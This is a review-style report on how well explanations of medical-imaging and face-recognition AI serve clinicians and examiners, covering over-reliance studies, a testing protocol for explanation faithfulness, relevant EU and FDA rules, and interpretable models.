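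The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat maps showed that something was wrong. In one example, the map highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

This is the hospital-marker problem again. A clinician might mistake the coloured bones for an imprecise outline of the lungs, or ignore the map because the prediction seems to fit the symptoms. Unlike the researchers who audited the COVID-19 classifiers, a doctor on a ward usually has one map and no way to test their interpretation of it.

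### Faster agreement

The form of an explanation can affect how carefully people check an AI's advice. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in 2024, that compared local and global explanations of advice on chest X-rays. The local explanation was a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the advice, while the global one was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, shown for comparison.

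Prinster and colleagues studied 220 physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right six times and wrong twice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one form of explanation.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
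| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians who saw boxes were correct in 75.7% of all cases, compared with 70.7% for those who did not. The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference could be due to chance, and two such cases per physician may have been too few to detect a real effect.

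Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice, which they called "simple trust". Physicians agreed faster when the advice came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. This saves time when the model is right but is a warning sign when it is wrong. The physicians didn't rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, or feel significantly more confident in their diagnoses, so a hospital that relied only on a questionnaire could miss the effect.

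Three expert radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical X-rays, so the experiment measured the effect of plausible explanations. It can't show how physicians would react to a real heat map, which might highlight an irrelevant area. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either form of explanation was better than the advice alone.

### Confidence and trust can rise without accuracy

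Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, confidence and trust separately in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system checks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the features and outlines them on the image. The features it lists are therefore ones it used to make the diagnosis.

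In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

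The AI diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about 6 points, and the explanation added another 0.9, which was not statistically significant. But the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses increased too, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the increase could be chance, but it would be a serious problem if real.

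The clinicians' trust did not depend on the system's confidence. In the third phase, which also displayed that confidence, the average trust score was 6.95 when confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low. If the explanations had helped clinicians judge individual diagnoses, we might expect a larger difference. All the clinicians went through the phases in the same order, so practice or familiarity with the system may account for some of the changes between phases.

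People's reported trust may also differ from their behavior. In a 2023 experiment on admission to intensive care, *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* found that physicians moved their ratings an average of 34% of the way towards the software's advice. For example, a physician who gave a rating of 40 before seeing advice of 80 would move to about 54. Yet the physicians' median reported trust in the software was 4 out of 10.

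Explanations don't reliably increase trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a 2024 review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one reached no clear conclusion. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found no significant change in trust, satisfaction or understanding. Higher trust is good only if the model is trustworthy, so neither result shows whether the explanations improved decisions.

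### Adding a clinical interpretation to SHAP

A list of SHAP scores can be hard for a doctor to interpret, so researchers have tried adding a clinical explanation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) compared the model's result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with both SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products.

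The doctors were most willing to accept the advice when it came with a clinical interpretation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of how much they would like to use the system frequently was 2.97 for the result alone, 3.63 with SHAP and 4.08 with SHAP and the interpretation. Their ratings of unnecessary complexity hardly changed (1.97, 1.97 and 1.94), so the extra text didn't seem to burden them.

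This is a good reason to explain SHAP scores in clinical language, but it doesn't show that clinical language can replace the scores, because the preferred display included both. Acceptance, trust and satisfaction don't measure whether doctors would reject a wrong recommendation. A clear interpretation could make a misleading score more persuasive, for instance by presenting a positive temperature score as advice to cool the patient.

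### Citations and wrong answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives stronger evidence that supporting material can increase over-reliance. Forty-six physicians answered clinical questions first without help and then with a language model, producing 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The study also separated the cases in which the physician and the model had disagreed about the right answer. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on whether the model's answer had a supporting citation:

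| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the correct answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept the correct answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians treated a citation as a reason to believe the answer, which helped when the answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. The model's answer may not have depended on the cited source, so a citation can be persuasive without being a faithful explanation.

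The size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison is between answers with and without a supporting citation, which may also have differed in other ways, such as question difficulty. There were probably also few cases in which a physician was right and the model wrong, since the 95% confidence interval for the 64.6% figure is wide (51.0% to 78.4%).

### When explanations improved diagnosis

Some experiments have found that people perform better when an AI's prediction comes with an explanation. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% with predictions alone and 83.8% with explained predictions. The confidence interval for the improvement was 1.1 to 8.3 points.

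The radiologists found 90.4% of diseased cases in both groups, so the gain in balanced accuracy must have come from fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy averages the results for diseased and healthy images, so correct answers on healthy images must have risen from about 68% to 77%. False alarms can lead to unnecessary scans and procedures.

A later melanoma experiment also had more favourable results than the one by Chanda and colleagues. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes. Explanations raised balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations, a modest gain of roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every 36 images. The dermatologists' eyes also paused on more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests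 that disagreement made them work harder.

A third experiment found no clear benefit from explanations. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added to the predictions. The last increase was not significant.

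| Task | Explanation | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of respiratory failure, standard model | Heat map | 1.5 points |
| Melanoma, 2024 | Named and outlined features | 0.9 points |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Detailed dermatological explanation | 2.8 points |
| Brain MRI | SmoothGrad map | 0.8 points |
| Lung lesions | Visual explanation | 4.7 points |

All five gains are positive, so explanations probably help a little when the advice is reasonably good. The tasks and measures differ too much for a precise comparison, and people could also gain a few points of average accuracy by agreeing more often with a model that is usually right. The evidence is generally weak. The 2026 review classed only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

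### Why the results differ

The task probably explains part of the difference. A radiologist looking for a lung lesion can inspect the highlighted spot and see whether anything is there. A map for pneumonia is harder to check because heart failure can affect the same part of the lung and the diagnosis also depends on symptoms and blood tests.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about AI explanations of cancer staging, which describes how far a cancer has spread. An explanation that marked individual lesions helped the radiologists find local errors, and finding one lowered their confidence. But it didn't let them check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. An explanation that followed clinical reasoning more closely created the most trust but took more mental effort to read.

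The effect of experience is less consistent. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. Chanda and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.2) in the opposite direction. The group whose accuracy fell most with explanations reported rarely examining skin with a dermatoscope. Perhaps a beginner can use a simple mark on an X-ray but can't judge whether a lesion has the "pseudopods" that an explanation mentions.

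In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, which type of explanation worked better also depended on the simulated AI's stated confidence, and the effect differed between radiologists and non-radiologists. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low.

Expertise only partly protects against wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They were given suggested ratings, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers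 rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

The share of wrong advice also varies between experiments, from none in the strep throat study to 25% in the chest X-ray study by Prinster and colleagues and 30% in the mammogram study. If a model is wrong only 2% of the time in practice, readers may become less watchful than they were in the laboratory. An average over all cases would barely show this, because the advice would be correct in 98% of them.

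Besides improving the explanation, another way to reduce over-reliance is "cognitive forcing", which changes the procedure so that readers have to think about the case themselves, for example by recording a diagnosis before they see the model's. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes earlier research in which people often followed wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to stop and review the case.

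### Face examiners

Controlled tests of whether heat maps help face examiners are hard to find. Most experiments with examiners have studied the candidates that a matcher selects. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, White and colleagues gave professional examiners a probe and the eight most similar passport photographs from a gallery of more than a million. The examiners identified the right person about 70% of the time. The matcher predated deep learning, so this figure may not apply to current systems.

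A better matcher can make the examiner's job harder. Clothier and colleagues found that newer matchers filled the candidate list with more convincing lookalikes than older ones did. Examiners then chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and were less likely to reject the whole list when the person was absent. The matcher and examiner together may still perform better, since a better matcher is more likely to put the right person on the list.

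The matching algorithm also affects which mistakes untrained people notice. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces selected with one of four algorithms. Nine of the pairs showed different people. The volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. How well they detected false matches depended on the algorithm and its security setting. Border staff would normally see far fewer impostors and may be less suspicious.

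These experiments vary the matcher, its settings or the candidates, so they don't show how examiners respond to a displayed similarity score or heat map. The medical results are a reason for caution. When a matcher confuses two lookalikes, a faithful heat map may highlight eyes or a jaw that really are similar, which could make the examiner more confident in the false match.

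## The evaluation needed before an explanation is relied on

An explanation can be inaccurate about the model, or it can be accurate and still lead the reader to a worse decision. A hospital or police force needs to test for both, and it makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Nobody has established general pass marks, so the tester should set their own before seeing any results.

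| Step | What to report | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question and the reader | The reader, the decision, the exact question, and the kinds of image or patient the model was built for | Nobody can judge whether the later results are relevant |
| 2. Replace the trained weights with random ones | Similarity of the maps before and after, next to the similarity between maps of different cases | The map mostly shows the image, so reject the method |
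| 3. Remove parts of the input | Results for at least two ways of removing, each with a random order and confidence intervals | The ranking is no better than chance, or the test can't tell |
| 4. Plant a cue | How often the map marks the cue when the model uses it, and when it doesn't | A map can't be used to confirm or rule out a shortcut |
| 5. Measure stability | Variation over reruns, retrained models and small input changes, and step 3 repeated for each group of people | One map is not enough, or the method is unsafe for some groups |
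| 6. Test readers | Accuracy with and without the explanation, separately for right and wrong outputs | The explanation persuades people without helping them judge the model |
| 7. Repeat after each update | The model version that each result belongs to | Earlier results no longer apply, so withdraw the explanation until it passes again |

### A chest X-ray model

Suppose a hospital wants to show radiologists a Grad-CAM map whenever a convolutional network reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray. Grad-CAM can address which areas raised the pneumonia score, but a network trained on radiologists' outlines of pneumonia is better for locating it. The radiologists can't run experiments to investigate a strange map. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, suggest sketching possible explanations and showing them to clinicians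 first, to check whether they fit the way clinicians reason.

For the second step, an engineer randomises the network's weights and makes the maps again. Explanations of risk models need an equivalent check. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a "white box check", which applies the explanation method to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, and compares the result with the model's known logic. A method that explains a small tree incorrectly is unlikely to do better on a neural network.

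The removal test needs realistic ways of removing image regions. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring them or filling them in from neighbouring tissue, and advise against black or solid-coloured patches. The hospital could run the test with both recommended methods, comparing Grad-CAM's order with a random order each time. If Grad-CAM beats the random order with only one method, the result is inconclusive, and choosing the favourable method afterwards would invalidate the test.

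The hospital should also report the early part of the removal curve, because a radiologist looks mainly at the brightest areas of a map. Looking only at this part can change the ranking of methods. On the breast MRI network that Poolpol and colleagues tested, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion test. Over the first 30% of the image, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better, scoring 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM and 0.173 for random order, but the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped, so neither was clearly better. The report should also state whether the tester tracked confidence in the predicted diagnosis or in the true one, because Poolpol and colleagues point out that results can depend on this choice.

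To plant a cue, the engineer trains two copies of the network. In the first copy's training data, a small tag appears on every pneumonia X-ray and no others. In the second copy's data, the tag appears at random, so it predicts nothing. After confirming that only the first copy responds to the tag, the engineer counts how often each copy's map peaks on it. If the rates are 90% and 5%, a highlighted tag is 18 times as likely when the network relies on the tag as when it doesn't. If they are 90% and 60%, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. The engineer should also test a cue that has no location, such as a slight blur over the whole image. Grad-CAM will probably miss this kind of cue, and the hospital should tell radiologists about that limitation.

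Grad-CAM gives the same map on every rerun, so the stability test mainly checks whether the map changes when the network is retrained or the image is slightly altered. Maps from two retrained networks, A and B, may differ because the networks rely on different evidence. The engineer can check this by removing regions from B's input in the order given by A's map. If A's map works as well on B as B's own map does, the differences between the maps don't reflect differences in the evidence the networks use.

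The small image changes used to test an explanation should resemble those a scanner makes. Lago and colleagues varied the radiation dose in synthetic mammograms and found that the heat maps changed noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable. They also show a map after a 50-degree rotation, which is much larger than ordinary patient movement.

An average can hide a group for which the maps are useless. If the map beats random order by 0.20 for 90% of patients and is no better than random order for the other 10%, the overall margin is still 0.18. The hospital should report the removal test separately by sex, age group, ethnicity and type of X-ray machine, with enough patients in each group for a meaningful confidence interval.

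Before recruiting readers, the hospital can run a simpler check, which Jin and colleagues call "informative plausibility". It tests whether explanations look more reasonable when the model is right than when it is wrong. Radiologists who don't know the true diagnosis could rate how reasonable the maps look in both kinds of case. If the ratings are the same, readers can't use a map's plausibility to spot the model's errors.

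The reader test should randomly assign radiologists to see the prediction alone or the prediction with its map. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in radiologists' accuracy from 60% to 50% when the prediction is wrong, at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about 385 readings of wrong predictions in each group. If each radiologist reads 20 of these cases, each group needs at least 20 radiologists, and probably more, because one person's readings tend to resemble each other. A third group could see maps taken from other patients. If those maps raise confidence just as much, radiologists are responding to the presence of a map rather than its content.

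After an update, the engineer can rerun steps 2 to 5 on stored X-rays at little cost. The reader test is expensive, so a hospital might start with a smaller version and repeat the full test if the maps or the model's typical errors have changed.

### A face matcher

Suppose a police unit wants to use CorrRISE maps when its matcher links a surveillance image to a photograph of a suspect. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) describe four possible readers, who differ in how much detail they need and how quickly they must act. A police officer in an active situation needs only minimal support for the match, while a detective building a case needs more. A jury needs to know, in plain language, how the system performs in similar situations, and a convicted person preparing an appeal may want every detail. One heat map can't serve all four,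 so the unit has to test the map with its intended reader.

The unit must also state the threshold and whether the question is "Why did this pair match?" or "Why A rather than B?" The remaining steps are possible, but several have no known answer to compare the map with:

| Test | How to run it | Is there a known answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The supplier does this, because a closed product doesn't expose its weights | Yes: the map should lose its structure |
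| Removal | Blur and fill regions, separately for genuine and impostor pairs | No: only a comparison with random order |
| Repainted feature | The inpainting game | Partly: the edited region, but not which pixels in it matter |
| Planted background cue | Train a copy on photographs where the background identifies the person | Yes, for that copy |
| Reruns | Repeat CorrRISE with different random masks | Yes: the model hasn't changed, so neither should the map |
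| Retraining | Compare maps from separately trained matchers | No: a faithful map may have to change |
| Examiners | Include false matches between lookalikes | Yes for identity, no for the reason the matcher was wrong |

The gap is most serious for false matches in real casework. An examiner most needs to know why the matcher confused two people, but nobody knows in advance which parts of the faces caused the confusion. The repainted faces provide an answer only for differences that a computer added. The unit can show that CorrRISE beats a random order on false matches as a group, but this doesn't establish that the map for any particular one is correct.

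A matcher may produce more false matches among people of one ethnicity, and its maps may also be less faithful for them. The unit should therefore test the maps on false matches from each ethnic group instead of relying on a test with mostly genuine pairs.

### What published guidance recommends

Phillips and Przybocki, who work at NIST, set out four principles for face recognition and other biometrics:

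- **Explanation:** the system gives evidence or reasons for every decision.
- **Interpretable:** each group of users can understand the explanation and use it in their work.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation describes how the system reached its decision, whether or not the decision was correct.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system flags cases it was not designed or tested for, such as a profile photograph given to a matcher built for frontal faces.

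The third principle requires explanations to be faithful, but Phillips and Przybocki name no test for this. In 2020 they wrote that researchers had not developed performance metrics for explanations. Researchers have since applied the inpainting game and removal tests to face maps, so a developer can now test, at least partly, whether an explanation meets the principle.

The guidelines from Jin and colleagues are more specific about testing and set five criteria: understandability, clinical relevance, truthfulness, informative plausibility and computing time. Truthfulness has to come before plausibility, because a clinician who judges a model by its explanation assumes that the explanation is true. Jin and colleagues suggest checking truthfulness with removal tests or with synthetic data where the right answer is known. They evaluated 16 common heat-map methods on two tasks that combine several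 types of medical image, and found all 16 inadequate for clinical use because they failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility.

Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose almost the reverse order. They test consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity (their term for faithfulness), and finally usefulness to readers. An explanation should pass each stage before moving to the next, which avoids testing poor explanations on doctors.

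This order could discard the most valuable explanations. A map that correctly shows a network relying on a hospital marker would fail the plausibility stage, so nobody would test whether it was right. Lago and colleagues themselves describe such a map as potentially faithful to a flawed classifier, and they say plausibility and fidelity need to be evaluated independently. Testing faithfulness first would keep the map and expose the flaw. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* summarises a 2026 framework in which Savage and colleagues also begin with technical robustness and warn against persuasive explanations that fail basic checks.

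One of Lago and colleagues' examples also shows how easily a fidelity test can mislead. When they removed the area a map ranked highest, the map changed a lot but the prediction did not, and they took the change in the map as a sign of higher fidelity. A removal test would count the unchanged prediction against the map, because the prediction did not depend on that area, at least while the rest of the image was available.

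Innani and colleagues propose that explanations in pathology should need more evidence as the risk of their use rises. A heat map with no numerical test may be enough for low-risk work, such as sorting slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk uses should require measures of faithfulness, and high-risk uses should require several explanation methods and tests at several hospitals. They recommend showing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based explanation together, and describing where they disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

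*FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of consensus recommendations for medical imaging, also calls for quantitative evaluation of explanations. The guidance broadly agrees that explanations need testing, but gives little help in deciding what counts as a pass. Lago and colleagues set no thresholds because the right ones depend on the application.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which would normally include the chest X-ray model. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage and remote biometric identification. Remote identification means identifying people by comparing them with a database without their active involvement, as when police search a gallery with a surveillance image. A passport gate that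 only confirms a traveller's claimed identity does not count as remote identification.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

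Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. It applies to most of the uses in Annex III, with exceptions under EU or national law. A person whom police identify through a gallery search may therefore have this right, but a patient can't claim it merely because a high-risk medical device analysed their X-ray.

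None of the three articles prescribes a test of faithfulness. A badly misleading heat map would arguably breach Articles 13 and 14, because it would prevent users from interpreting the output correctly. But a developer could describe its heat maps in the instructions without checking them against the model.

These duties also start later than the Act originally required. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

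In the United States, the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A model that reads patient records might qualify, but software that analyses medical images can't, so the chest X-ray model is a device with or without a heat map. The FDA's 2024 transparency principles, written with the Canadian and British regulators, recommend telling users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations, and its logic when available.

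These documents don't require a test of faithfulness either. Innani and colleagues say that neither the FDA nor the European device rules specify what evidence of explainability is sufficient, so developers don't know what to provide or reviewers what to ask for. The framework from Lago and colleagues could help fill this gap, but it is research by FDA staff, not official guidance.

### Validation instead of explanation

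Some researchers would stop showing explanations for individual patients, given how many tests an explanation can fail. Innani and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argued that current methods often give false hope for decisions about individual patients. On this view, hospitals should focus on validating the model thoroughly on different groups of patients. Doctors already use some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work.

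This is a good argument against displaying an untested heat map. Validation measures whether the model gets the right answer, which matters more to a patient than whether a map is faithful. People can also use validation results to answer some of the questions they bring to explanations. For example, a jury would probably learn more from the matcher's false match rate on similar images than from a heat map of two faces.

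But validation can miss a shortcut that is also in the test data, such as the hospital marker. Someone has to suspect the marker before they can design a test that exposes the problem. Innani and colleagues take the middle position that explanations are not always necessary but can help in high-stakes decisions and regulatory review.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* rejects post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model, and any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly, and disputes the common belief that such models have to be less accurate.

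Ozturk and colleagues tested this idea on faces with RRFNet, their patch-based matcher. It turns each patch into its own embedding and averages them to represent the face. The similarity between two faces is then a sum over every pair of patches:

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢ · gⱼ) / (|Σᵢ fᵢ| |Σⱼ gⱼ|)

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the embeddings of patches in the first and second images. With 33 small patches per face, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 terms.

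| | ArcFace | RRFNet, 56×56 patches | RRFNet, 28×28 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | 95.09% | 95.46–95.69% | 94.99–95.20% |
| Training time | 17 hours | 49 hours | 81 hours |
| Time to compare a pair | 0.11 seconds | 0.21 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

The ranges cover three versions of each RRFNet, trained with different shares of the patches hidden. RRFNet loses almost no accuracy, and the larger patches brought a small gain. About two-thirds of the best version's gain came from one benchmark, where beards and moustaches vary. The main drawback is training time, which rose to three to five times that of ArcFace. The design matters, because an older patch-based network, BagNet, averaged only 91.06% or 92.75%, depending on its patch size. The benchmarks also don't show whether RRFNet remains comparably accurate at the very strict thresholds that operators use.

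RRFNet's sum shows exactly how much each pair of patches contributes, but an examiner can't see why two patches count as similar, because a deep network produces their embeddings. Patches can also match in unexpected places. In LFW pairs of photographs of the same person, a patch's closest match lay in the same position on the other face only 46.2% of the time, and this fell to 20.3% when the photographs combined frontal and profile views.

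Even an exact contribution is easy to misread. Suppose the first face has patches (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The four dot products are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and dividing their sum by the lengths gives a similarity of 0.95. The first face's second patch contributes 0.32 of this. But without that patch, the similarity would still be 0.89, because removing it also changes the length of the first face's embedding. An examiner therefore can't use the contribution alone to predict how much the similarity would change if that part of the face were hidden.

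*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinical model that selects a fixed number of pieces of each input, passes only those to its classifier, and uses them as the explanation. It keeps 30 of 100 square patches from a set of CT slices and 20 of 81 clinical features from the same patient's records.

SMILE also shows little sign of reducing accuracy. It predicted the severity of COVID-19 correctly in 92.4% of cases, against 83.3% for the best rival. The comparison may overstate SMILE's advantage, because the other three rivals scored between 68.4% and 73.2%, no better than answering "mild" for everyone in a dataset where 73% of patients had mild symptoms. A cleaner test used the same pretrained networks to grade glaucoma with and without SMILE's selection. With the better network, selection increased agreement with the correct grade (Cohen's kappa) from 70.1% to 72.4%, but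 the dataset had only 100 patients. SMILE's AUROC was lower than the best rival's for Alzheimer's disease (90.3% against 91.6%) and for depression (73.5% against 82.2%).

Yang and colleagues report that SMILE's explanations are more faithful than those from LIME and SHAP. When they kept only the parts of the COVID-19 scans that each method selected, confidence fell by 30.2% for SMILE, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. This test favours SMILE because its classifier learned from partial images, while LIME and SHAP explained a similar network without the built-in selection.

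The 30.2% fall is also surprising, because removing the unselected patches should change nothing if SMILE's classifier uses only the selected ones. Perhaps the selector chose different patches when it received the reduced image, or the unselected patches were dimmed instead of removed. In either case, the displayed patches would not fully explain the prediction.

A selector could also hide a shortcut. Suppose it detects a hospital marker and keeps patches from the left lung if the marker is present and from the right lung if it is absent. The classifier could then base its diagnosis on which lung the patches came from. The radiologist would see only lung tissue, although the marker determined the output. Built-in explanations therefore also need steps 3 to 7 of the protocol, and the planted cue would be the most informative test for SMILE.

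### Keeping explanations for audits

Many hospitals and police forces buy closed products, so they can't replace the software with a readable model, but they can still use post-hoc explanations to look for faults. An auditor is better placed than a clinician to use an imperfect saliency map, because the auditor can edit the image and check whether the highlighted feature matters, as the researchers did with the COVID-19 classifiers. A misleading map would lead the auditor to run an unnecessary experiment, but it could lead a clinician to give a patient the wrong treatment.

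An audit that finds nothing may still reassure people wrongly, because it can miss faults. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model relies on a shortcut, and the auditor's method detects 30% of shortcuts without false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a shortcut is still 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. If the method detects 90% of shortcuts, the chance falls to about 2%. An auditor therefore needs the detection rate from the planted-cue test before reporting that a model looks sound.
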